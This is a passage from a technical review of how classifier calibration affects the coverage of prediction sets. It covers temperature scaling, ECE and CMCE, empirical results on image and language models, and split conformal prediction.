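| 1.01 | 0.598 | 0.899 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

As T falls from 1 to 0.32, the classifier becomes badly overconfident and anticipated coverage rises by almost 10 points, but realized coverage doesn't change because the sets stay the same. Between 0.32 and 0.31 the probabilities hardly change, but the top one passes 0.9, so gazelle drops out and realized coverage falls by 30 points. Raising T even slightly above 1 flattens the probabilities and adds hartebeest, because the correct probabilities of the first two labels sum to exactly 0.9.

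In a varied collection of photographs, the prediction sets for different photographs change at different temperatures, so average coverage changes more smoothly with temperature, as it did in the object detector experiment.

The nominal level matters as much as the temperature. At the 80% level, the classifier with T = 2 and the correct classifier both return impala and gazelle. At the 50% level, the correct classifier returns only impala, but the classifier with T = 2 still returns both animals because its top probability is only 0.47. Haußmann and colleagues also warn that coverage can be correct at one level while the probabilities are miscalibrated at others.

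The same jumps occur when language models generate text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a common method called top-p or nucleus sampling draws the next word from a cumulative set with level p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes how this set expands when the probabilities are flat and contracts when they are peaked. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is" after the words "My name". With p = 0.95, the set contains only "is" and excludes "was", which is also a good continuation. If the model had assigned "is" a probability of 0.94, the set would have included at least one more word.

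### A fixed threshold has no single direction

The fixed-threshold rule compares each label's probability with t and does not use the running total. Sharpening raises the probabilities of the more likely labels and lowers those of the less likely ones, so it can move a label's probability above or below t. The table shows realized coverage for the three classifiers from the first example.

| Threshold | Overconfident (0.94, 0.06, 0.00) | Correct (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Underconfident (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) |
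|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.7 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| t = 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| t = 0.25 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| t = 0.15 | 60% | 90% | 100% |

At t = 0.25, sharpening removes gazelle from the set, which lowers coverage from 90% to 60%. At t = 0.7, it adds impala to an empty set, which raises coverage from 0% to 60%. Flattening can also add or remove labels. It adds hartebeest at t = 0.15 but removes impala, the only label in the set, at t = 0.5.

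For small changes in temperature, there is an exact dividing line between the labels that rise and those that fall. The derivative of $\ln p_k$ with respect to 1/T is

$$\ln p_k + H, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Slight sharpening therefore raises the labels with probabilities above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the line is at about 0.41. If t is above the line, slight sharpening can only add labels to the set, and if t is below it, slight sharpening can only remove them.

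The cutoff between probabilities that sharpening raises and those it lowers differs between inputs, so with a single threshold, sharpening can remove labels from some sets and add labels to others. Suppose t = 0.2, and a clear photograph has true probabilities (0.7, 0.22, 0.08), while a murky one has 0.19 for its top label and 0.09 for each of nine others. With correct probabilities, the clear photograph gets two labels and the murky one gets none. Sharpening with T = 0.8 lowers the clear photograph's second probability from 0.22 to 0.18 and raises the murky one's top probability from 0.19 to 0.22, so each photograph gets one label. Coverage falls from 92% to 70% for the clear photograph and rises from 0% to 19% for the murky one.

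The coverage gap is more predictable than coverage itself. Both rules include labels from the most probable down, so an input's anticipated coverage is always a running total of the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier's only fault is that it sharpens the true probabilities, these totals are never too low, so realized coverage can't exceed anticipated coverage at any t. At t = 0.7, for example, sharpening increases realized coverage to 60%, but anticipated coverage is 94%. A developer who uses the probabilities to choose a t with 90% anticipated coverage will therefore get at most 90% realized coverage.

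The two rules differ most when the probabilities are extremely flattened. With 1,000 labels of almost equal probability, the cumulative rule includes about 900 labels at the 90% level, while a fixed threshold of 0.05 includes none.

### Small errors on hundreds of labels

A classifier with many labels can be right about its top label and still produce very large cumulative sets. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and, for a certain kind of image, the top label is correct 73% of the time, nine similar labels are each correct 3% of the time, and the other 990 are never correct. A 90% set built from these true probabilities contains the top label and six of the similar ones, and it includes the correct label 91% of the time.

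Now suppose the classifier gives the top label its correct probability of 0.73, but gives each of the 990 impossible labels 0.0002. Those 990 labels total 0.198, which leaves 0.008 for each of the nine similar labels. The ten plausible labels now sum to 0.802, so the rule has to add 490 impossible labels to collect the remaining 0.098. The set grows from 7 labels to 500, although no probability is off by more than 2.2 percentage points. An ECE computed on images like these would be zero, because the top label's confidence is exactly right.

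The size of the set depends on whether the tail's total probability exceeds α. If each impossible label had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the tail would sum to 0.099, the ten plausible labels would sum to 0.901, and the set would contain only those ten. When the tail's total exceeds α, the set must include labels from the tail to reach 1 − α. Smaller individual probabilities then make the set larger, because it takes more labels to make up the same shortfall.

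A fixed threshold avoids this accumulation because it tests each label's probability separately. With t = 0.005, the rule returns the ten plausible labels and none of the impossible ones. The probabilities still understate coverage, since they imply 80% when the sets always contain the true label.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, found oversized sets in nine image classifiers with 1,000 labels, even after temperature scaling. At the 90% level, cumulative sets averaged between 10 and 75 labels, depending on the classifier, while sets with a fixed number of top labels reached 90% coverage with only two to seven. They attribute the large sets to badly miscalibrated tail probabilities and add that the order of the unlikely labels is mostly random.

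Temperature scaling has only one adjustable parameter, so it can't correct the top label and the tail independently. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) makes a similar objection for language models, where the tail can contain tens of thousands of words. It argues that temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of the most probable word and is unsuitable for adjusting the size of the set.

The cumulative sets of Angelopoulos and colleagues were large, but they contained the true label for slightly less than 90% of images. Large sets and missed labels can occur together because they can affect different images.

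### Errors that cancel across inputs

Suppose a classifier is overconfident on a quarter of the antelope photographs and underconfident on the rest, with the same probabilities as in the first example. The cumulative sets contain the true label for 60% of the first group and 100% of the second, where they list every label. Coverage averages exactly 90%, so someone who checks only the average will wrongly conclude that the sets work.

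Anticipated coverage is 98.5% in this case, so comparing it with realized coverage would reveal the problem. But this comparison can also miss problems, because positive and negative gaps on different inputs can cancel out.

Choosing the cutoff from labelled data corrects average coverage but not the errors on individual inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose a cutoff this way for one classifier, and its sets contained the true label for 90% of 20,000 test images. Coverage was 88% for sets with at most one label, which made up 58% of the total, and 97% for sets with more than 100 labels, which made up about 3%. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports the same 97% for the largest sets and says the method under-covers easy examples and over-covers difficult ones.

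Angelopoulos and colleagues included the last label at random, which may explain part of the difference. Even an oracle's sets miss the true label more often when the rule has dropped a label. At the 80% level, the oracle's one-label sets for the murky antelopes contain the true label 60% of the time, and its two-label sets contain it 90% of the time. But dropping one label out of several hundred makes almost no difference to coverage, so random inclusion can't explain the 97%.

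Large sets can also miss the true label more often than small ones. When Angelopoulos and colleagues added a heavy penalty for large sets, coverage of the small sets rose to 93%, while sets with four to six labels covered only 83%, even though the average was still 90%. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) likewise found that even when average coverage is correct, the rate of misses varies with the classifier's confidence and with how far the classifier is from the best possible one. The inputs with too many misses may belong mostly to one group of people, which an average would also hide.

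### What each error costs

Under-coverage makes a stated guarantee false. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to rule out stomach cancer even when a stomach ache is the most likely diagnosis. If the doctor rules out every disease outside a 90% set, the true diagnosis should be ruled out at most one time in ten. With the overconfident probabilities from the first example, it would be ruled out four times in ten. The short set also looks like a confident diagnosis, so it gives the doctor no reason to order another test.

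The same mistake can occur in automated systems. Kazantsev and colleagues describe systems that proceed only if the set is small enough. Suppose a system labels an antelope automatically when its set has one label, and otherwise refers the photograph to a person. With correct probabilities, it would refer every photograph in the example. With overconfident ones, it would refer none, and 40% of its labels would be wrong. With underconfident ones, it would refer every photograph, including many clear enough to label automatically.

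Over-coverage still satisfies a guarantee of at least 90% coverage, but it makes the sets less useful. A cautious user who picks the action with the best worst-case result has to consider every label in the set, so an extra label can worsen that result but never improve it. For example, a list of 500 diseases may leave a doctor with no treatment that is acceptable for all of them. Users can see that such a set is too large, but they need true labels to detect under-coverage.

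How much it matters that a set misses the truth or is too large depends on the user. With the overconfident, correct and underconfident antelope sets, the expert verifier in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* would be right 60%, 90% and 100% of the time. The random guesser would be right 60%, 45% and 33% of the time, and so would do best with the overconfident sets, which break the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a user who cares about average results to act on a prediction set. It considers it more reasonable to assume that users are cautious in settings such as medical diagnosis.

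In the object detector of Timans and colleagues, both kinds of error affect the margin left around each object's estimated position, because the system uses the widest margin that any label in the set requires. If the set omits the true label, the margin may be too narrow. If sets contain all 80 labels, every object gets the margin for the type of object that is hardest to locate, which might make a vehicle steer around empty space. In their main experiments, the cumulative sets included the true label less often than the 99% target, but the margins still contained the objects as often as intended, probably because using the widest margin left extra room.

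## How large are the errors in trained classifiers, and which measure reveals them?

At the 90% level, the coverage of cumulative sets is within one percentage point of 90% for some image classifiers. In the worst case, it is 40 points too low, even though that classifier had supposedly been corrected. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide to these shortfalls, since the correction cut that classifier's ECE by almost half. Measuring coverage directly is a better test and needs less data.

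### Coverage is easier to measure than calibration error

To test a fixed rule, a developer counts how many labelled test cases have a set that contains the true label. If the cases are independent, the standard error of a measured coverage c is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and 90% coverage, this is 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A rule with a true coverage of 90% will therefore usually score between about 88% and 92%. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so testing a classifier with 10,000 labels takes no more cases than testing one with three. Small groups are harder, because a group of 50 cases has a standard error of 4.2 points. The test cases also have to be new. A developer who picks a threshold and measures its coverage on the same cases will tend to get a flattering result.

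ECE needs bins, and in small samples it is too high on average. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its top label is right about 80% of the time in each of 15 equally full bins. With 1,000 inputs, each bin has about 67, and chance alone moves a bin's accuracy by 3.9 points on average. ECE takes the absolute value in every bin, so these chance errors don't cancel, and the classifier's ECE averages about 3.9 points. With 10,000 inputs it would still average about 1.2 points. Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but then real overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin.

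The absolute difference between measured coverage and the nominal level has the same bias, but the bias is smaller because only one number has to be estimated. When the nominal level and the true coverage are both 90%, the absolute difference measured on 1,000 cases averages about 0.8 percentage points.

Bins are unnecessary if the true probabilities are known. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) uses 365 versions of 92 problems in which the true probability follows from the information given, such as counts or conditional probabilities. It mainly tests Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a decision instead of text. Porcedda put each question to Jev ten times in each of three formats and averaged the answers. The average distance from the true probability was 8 points when Jev judged a statement directly, 11 points when it used a ten-level scale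 of truth, and 24 points when it chose between "True" and "False".

For two labels, this distance is half the sum of the absolute errors, which limits the coverage gap for every rule based on the vector. So on these questions, the same model given the same facts could have a gap as large as 24 points in one format but no larger than 8 in another. These results show that a model's calibration can depend heavily on the form of the question, although artificial probability problems may not resemble the questions people ask in practice.

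### An error measure for cumulative sets

Kazantsev and colleagues define two measures that test sums of probabilities instead of the top probability alone. The simpler one is the distance between realized coverage and the nominal level for cumulative sets at a single level:

$$\alpha\text{-CMCE} = \big|\,\text{realized coverage} - (1-\alpha)\,\big|.$$

The other is the cumulative mass calibration error (CMCE), which covers all levels at once. For each input, it takes the set of the most probable label, the set of the two most probable labels, and so on up to all K labels. N inputs give KN sets. It sorts these sets into bins by the sum of their predicted probabilities, then compares the average sum in each bin with the share of sets that contain the true label:

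$$\text{CMCE} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{j=1}^{b} |S_j|\,\big|\text{coverage}(S_j) - \text{mean sum}(S_j)\big|,$$

where $S_j$ is the collection of sets in bin j.

CMCE compares realized coverage with anticipated coverage, while the single-level distance compares it with the nominal level, so only the single-level distance counts the cumulative rule's usual overshoot as an error. A classifier that outputs a photograph's true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 still has a single-level distance of 10 points at the 80% level, because the rule returns two labels and covers 90%.

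CMCE has its own weakness when there are many labels, because it weights all K sets for an input equally. The overconfident antelope classifier outputs 0.94, 0.06 and 0.00 when the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its CMCE with 25 equal bins is 14.7 points. Adding 997 labels that never occur, and that the classifier correctly gives zero probability, lowers CMCE to 0.04 points, because almost all of the 1,000 sets for each photograph then contain every label that could be true. Realized coverage at the 90% level is still 60%. A small CMCE is therefore weak evidence that sets of a useful size are valid, and comparing values between datasets with different numbers of labels is misleading.

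### A better ECE can come with worse sets

Kazantsev and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of correcting probabilities. They used classifiers that others had trained on four image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes), and iNaturalist (10,000 species). The classifiers were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design. For each collection, they fitted every correction on a random 20% of the held-out images, measured the results on the other 80%, and repeated this with ten different splits.

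The paper tests ordinary temperature scaling and five other corrections from earlier work. Adaptive temperature scaling trains a small neural network to pick a temperature for each input. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a label's score into a probability, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both treat every label as a separate yes-or-no problem, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Venn-Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each input and label, once as if the label were true and once as if it were false, and merges the results. Dirichlet scaling uses a regression in which each label's score can affect every other label's probability. The paper also introduces two new methods. The first uses a single temperature chosen to minimise CMCE, and the second picks a temperature for each input that makes the probabilities in a conformal set sum to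 the nominal level where possible.

These are the results for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 at the 95% level. All errors are in percentage points.

| Correction | ECE | CMCE | Distance from 95% | Realized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.17 | 1.29 | 8.09 | 86.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.85 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 96.4% |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 15.04 | 1.95 | 8.75 | 86.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 5.93 | 1.73 | 2.27 | 92.7% |
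| Platt scaling | 14.56 | 1.46 | 3.42 | 98.4% |
| Venn-Abers | 8.14 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 99.4% |
| Dirichlet scaling | 40.77 | 3.41 | 35.76 | 59.2% |
| One temperature, minimising CMCE | 3.92 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 94.4% or 95.6% |
| Temperature per input, from conformal sets | 4.26 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 94.7% or 95.3% |

Kazantsev and colleagues give the distances without signs, but most of the signs follow from their results at other levels. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so at the 95% level any distance above 5 points must be a shortfall. Coverage also can't fall when the nominal level rises. Isotonic regression was 3.1 points from the target at the 99% level, so its coverage there must have been 95.9%, and its coverage at the 95% level must have been 92.7% rather than 97.3%. A cumulative set always contains the top label, so its coverage is at least as high as the classifier's accuracy, which was 72.6%. Temperature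 scaling's coverage at the 80% level must therefore have been 89.3%, because the other possible value, 70.7%, is below the accuracy.

The signs for Platt scaling and Venn-Abers depend on the paper's statement that every correction left accuracy at 72.6%. This can't be true of Dirichlet scaling, whose sets contained the true label only 59% of the time. Overfitting probably explains this low coverage, since the method fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 labels.

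For anyone relying on a guarantee of at least 95% coverage, it matters whether the error is above or below 95%. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling ended up similarly far from 95%, but only isotonic regression fell below it. Its sets missed the true label in 7.3% of cases instead of 5%.

The results for a ViT on iNaturalist at the 90% level are more extreme:

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | CMCE | Distance from 90% | Realized coverage |
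|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 49.73 | 5.55 | 9.61 | 99.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 78% | 13.16 | 0.28 | 4.64 | 94.6% |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 78% | 11.48 | 0.85 | 3.03 | 87.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 45% | 26.43 | 17.54 | 40.01 | 50.0% |
| Platt scaling | 47% | 13.97 | 24.59 | 32.98 | 57.0% |
| One temperature, minimising CMCE | 78% | 12.70 | 0.13 | 4.75 | 94.8% |
| Temperature per input, from conformal sets | 78% | 7.45 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 89.8% or 90.2% |

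Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 49.73 to 26.43, but its prediction sets contained the true species only half the time, compared with 99.6% of the time without correction. Platt scaling had an even lower ECE, almost as low as that of temperature scaling, yet its sets contained the true species only 57% of the time. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor either method over no correction, despite the loss of coverage.

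Much of the damage came from species missing from the data used for fitting. If those data contain no photograph of a species, the best-fitting step function is zero everywhere, so isotonic regression gives that species zero probability in every new photograph. Kazantsev and colleagues point out that even five examples per species would take 50,000 labelled images. ECE can still improve because it only compares the top probability with accuracy, and a correction that sharply lowers accuracy can bring the two closer together.

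The uncorrected classifier was mostly underconfident. Overconfidence could account for at most 22 of the 50 points of ECE, because the average top probability in any bin can exceed accuracy by no more than the error rate. The classifier's prediction sets met the guarantee of at least 90% coverage, but probably by listing a very large number of species.

The table omits Dirichlet scaling because, with 10,000 labels, the version that Kazantsev and colleagues used would have had to store more than a trillion numbers. It omits Venn-Abers because that method needs at least one example of every label. Small differences between the other rows mean little, since the ECE after temperature scaling, for example, had a standard deviation of 8 points across the ten splits. The collapse in coverage under isotonic regression is meaningful, because that coverage varied by only about half a point.

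A ViT with 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is a milder example. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both lowered its ECE from about 5 points to about 4. Before correction, its coverage at the 99% level was within 0.1 points of the target. Temperature scaling raised coverage to almost 100%, while isotonic regression lowered it to 96.6%, which is more than three times the allowed 1% miss rate. The two methods gave about the same ECE but moved coverage away from the target in opposite directions.

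### The answer depends on the level

The single-level distances can also mislead if a developer checks only one level. This table shows realized coverage at four levels for some of the same classifiers:

| Nominal level | CIFAR-100, uncorrected | CIFAR-100, temperature scaling | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet scaling | iNaturalist, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 80% | 89.3% | 58.8% | 49.1% |
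| 90% | 83.9% | 93.9% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 59.2% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 92.4% | about 99% | 59.7% | 51.0% |

The uncorrected CIFAR-100 classifier's prediction sets match their target coverage at the 80% level, but at 95% they miss the true label in 13% of cases instead of 5%. Overconfidence and overshoot probably cancel at 80%. The uncorrected probabilities were too high, which made the sets too small, but even correct probabilities would have produced coverage well above 80%, because the top label alone often has a probability far above 0.8. Temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence but not the overshoot, which would explain why coverage at the 80% level looks worse after scaling.

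Overshoot limits how well the single-level distance measures calibration in accurate classifiers. A ResNet-20's top label is correct for 92.6% of CIFAR-10 images, so its cumulative sets cover at least 92.6% unless the rule randomizes. At the 80% level, the distance is therefore at least 12.6 points, however good the probabilities. Temperature scaling reduced this classifier's ECE from about 4 points to 2, but raised the distance at the 80% level from 14.9 points to 15.9. Comparing realized coverage with anticipated coverage avoids this problem.

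The two right-hand columns show a failure that raising the level can't fix. After isotonic regression, raising the level from 80% to 99% increased coverage on iNaturalist by only 2 percentage points. The labels still outside the sets had probabilities at or near zero, and the true label was often among them.

On ImageNet, choosing a single temperature to minimise CMCE improved coverage at the 90% and 95% levels but worsened it at the 99% level. For a ViT that was already well calibrated, it lowered CMCE from 0.43 points to 0.02. The gap between actual and nominal coverage fell from 5.9 points to 3.1 at the 90% level and from 2.6 points to 0.2 at the 95% level. But the gap grew from 0.4 points to 0.9 at the 99% level, which is a large change when the sets should miss the true class only 1% of the time. ECE also rose, from 2.4 points to 5.8.

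### Good coverage with sets of 75 labels

In 2020, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment with nine ImageNet classifiers that shows what coverage does not measure. They built these cumulative 90% sets from temperature-scaled probabilities, without the conformal step that would have adjusted the cutoff. Because they included the last label at random, the anticipated coverage was exactly 90%, so any difference from 90% is a true coverage gap. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 images for fitting and another 20,000 for evaluation. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet-V2, a smaller and harder test set with the same classes, using 5,000 images for fitting and 5,000 for evaluation.

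| Classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet | Coverage | Labels per set | Accuracy, ImageNet-V2 | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 67.8% | 88.8% | 43.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 67.0% | 89.6% | 25.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 65.7% | 89.4% | 28.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 89.4% | 11.2 | 65.3% | 89.5% | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 11.8 | 63.4% | 89.4% | 30.3 |
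| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 89.5% | 13.4 | 58.8% | 89.7% | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 57.2% | 89.5% | 35.3 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 57.3% | 89.3% | 145.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 89.1% | 28.9 | 55.9% | 89.2% | 66.2 |

The ImageNet gaps are all between −0.4 and −1.5 points. They are probably real, because all nine classifiers fell short and the standard error is about 0.13 points, based on the 50,000 images that all the trials shared. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* repeated the test on the same nine architectures in 2024 and found nearly the same values, with coverage between 88.6% and 89.7%. A gap of one point is still small for most purposes.

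Inception and ResNet-18 had similar coverage and accuracy, but Inception's sets were almost five times as large. ResNeXt-101 was the most accurate of the nine models, yet its sets were also larger than those of ResNet-18, which made nearly 50% more errors. Only set size reveals the remaining errors on unlikely labels here, so a test of cumulative sets should report size as well as coverage.

### Overconfidence is no longer the rule for image classifiers

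Most research on calibration has found classifiers to be overconfident. The usual explanation, given in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, is that large models can memorise their training data and then push their confidence as high as possible. The review adds that some simple models, including logistic regression, are overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. But it cites evidence that recent image models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

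*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet images, the recent models were consistently underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the ViT. Earlier work had found that accuracy and calibration improved together, but this did not hold for these models.

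Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the ViT's to 2.1. In an underconfident model, it sharpens the probabilities, which can only remove labels from cumulative sets. A developer who assumes that every network is overconfident and therefore flattens its probabilities would make ConvNeXt's sets even larger. But Hekler and colleagues measured only calibration, not sets, and the ImageNet experiment above shows that a low ECE can leave substantial errors undetected among 1,000 labels.

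The pattern also depends on the images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, among both old and new models, on four medical collections (including X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs of skin). These collections had few classes, and some had fewer than a thousand images. A model's results on ImageNet are therefore a poor substitute for measuring coverage on the kind of images it will be used on.

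### Language models that are nearly certain and often wrong

Language models can report uncertainty in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most models that answer questions about images overstate their confidence, with OpenAI's o3 as an exception. Verbal reports are also of little use for building cumulative sets, because a statement such as "I am 90% sure" concerns one answer and gives no probabilities for the others. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, or to the letters of a multiple-choice question, form a complete vector.

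*Conformal Nucleus Sampling* tested the cumulative rule on next-word probabilities in 2023. The researchers ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and collected 245,923 probability vectors. Sets with a cumulative level of 0.9 contained the actual next word less than 90% of the time. At every level tested, the cutoff had to be higher than the desired coverage, which is a sign of overconfidence, and larger models were slightly worse. The overconfidence was greatest where a model appeared most certain. There, it tended to concentrate its probability on a few common function words when the real text was more varied.

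Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice medical exam questions. Most questions had four options. Mariya rescaled each model's probabilities for the option letters to sum to 1.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean top probability | ECE | Fitted T | ECE after temperature scaling |
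|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 38.6 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 48.6 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 24.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 30.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

In every row, ECE before scaling is almost exactly the mean top probability minus accuracy. The errors in nearly all the bins must therefore be in the same direction, so both models were overconfident across the whole range. Both also had worse Brier scores, which add up the squared errors of all the probabilities, than a model that gives every option the same probability.

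Mariya built only conformal sets, but the results let us calculate an upper limit on the coverage of the plain cumulative rule. Qwen gave its top option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, and was right on 65.6% of those. At the 90% level, the rule would give each of these questions a set with only the top option. That option is wrong for 34.4% of them, or 23.7% of all the English questions, so coverage can't exceed about 76%, even if every other set contains the right answer. The same calculation for Arabic gives a limit of 74%. Asking for 99% coverage wouldn't raise either limit, because the top option on these questions already has a probability above 0.99.

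These models are small and were run at reduced numerical precision to fit on one modest graphics card, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The gap between the languages is also hard to interpret, because the two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty. But the results show how large the errors can be when someone assumes that a model's probabilities for the answer options are accurate.

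After temperature scaling, Jais had a low ECE in both languages, but its probabilities contained little information. On 98% of the Arabic questions, the top option had a probability close to either 0.27 or 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from a blind guess among four options. Mariya also checked whether the top option's lead over the runner-up was larger when Jais answered correctly. In a random pair of Arabic questions, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, the correct one had the larger lead only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cumulative sets built from such probabilities have good coverage but exclude almost no options. For example, if the four options have probabilities of 0.31, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21, the set needs all four to reach 90%.

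## Does conformal prediction make calibrated probabilities unnecessary?

Conformal prediction makes calibrated probabilities unnecessary for average coverage. It chooses its threshold by counting how many held-out labelled examples the sets would cover, and the proof that the sets reach the nominal level does not assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The probabilities still affect how large the sets are and for which inputs they miss the true label. Better calibration can make the sets larger or smaller, or barely change them, depending on how the method uses the probabilities.

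### The procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier and n labelled examples that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use 500 such examples in their illustration. The literature calls these examples a calibration set, although the procedure doesn't calibrate any probabilities. It has four steps:

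1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y seems a poor fit for input x.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n held-out examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 500 examples and a nominal level of 90%, (n+1)(1−α) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The true labels of 49 examples score above it.

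### Why the coverage holds

The proof treats the new input and its unknown true label as one more example. It assumes that the n+1 examples are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this, but the assumption can fail if the new inputs come from a different source.

Suppose no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The set contains the true label when that label's score is at most $\hat q$, the k-th smallest held-out score. This happens exactly when fewer than k held-out scores are below the new one, so that its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. Therefore

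$$P(Y \in C(X)) = P(\text{rank} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so coverage is also below 1−α + 1/(n+1). At the 90% level, coverage with 500 examples is 451/501, or 90.02%. Ties between scores can only increase coverage. With fewer than nine examples at this level, k is larger than n, and the procedure must return every label.

The proof of the coverage guarantee uses only the ranks of the scores, so Romano and colleagues state the guarantee for any classifier, well calibrated or not. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even if the scores are random noise. With 1,000 labels and a 90% coverage target, random scores give sets of about 900 randomly chosen labels, which are useless even though they contain the true label 90% of the time.

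The classifier and the score have to be fixed before anyone computes the threshold. If a developer fits a temperature on the same examples that set the threshold, the temperature suits those examples better than it suits a new one, and the new example's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among theirs.

The guarantee also averages over possible held-out samples. For a particular sample of 500, true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, give a stronger guarantee, under which coverage is at least 1−α for all but a small share δ of held-out samples. Their method allows the sets to miss at most m held-out examples, where m is the largest number for which

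$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} < \delta.$$

For 500 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stronger guarantee allows 38 misses instead of 49. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities either.

### Two scores

The simplest score is one minus the label's predicted probability:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x, y) = 1 - \hat p_y(x).$$

LAC stands for least ambiguous set-valued classifier. A label's score is at most $\hat q$ when its probability is at least $1-\hat q$, so LAC is the fixed-threshold rule with t chosen from data.

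Adaptive prediction sets (APS), the method of Romano and colleagues, uses the cumulative probability down to the label. If y has rank r and $\hat p_{(j)}$ is the j-th largest probability,

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r-1} \hat p_{(j)}(x) + U\,\hat p_{(r)}(x),$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With the antelope probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the APS score of gazelle, the second label, is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. APS is the cumulative rule with random inclusion of the last label, except that $\hat q$ replaces 1−α as the total to reach.

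The three antelope classifiers from earlier show what the replacement does. Their cumulative sets at the 90% level had one, two and three labels. With a very large held-out sample, APS gives all three classifiers the same sets:

| Classifier | Predicted probabilities | APS threshold | Set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.999 | Impala, gazelle | 90% |
| Correct | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.900 | Impala, gazelle | 90% |
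| Underconfident | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.807 | Impala, gazelle | 90% |

The correction is perfect here because all the photographs have the same vector. When vectors differ between inputs, a single threshold can't correct every error.

### What the threshold reveals about calibration

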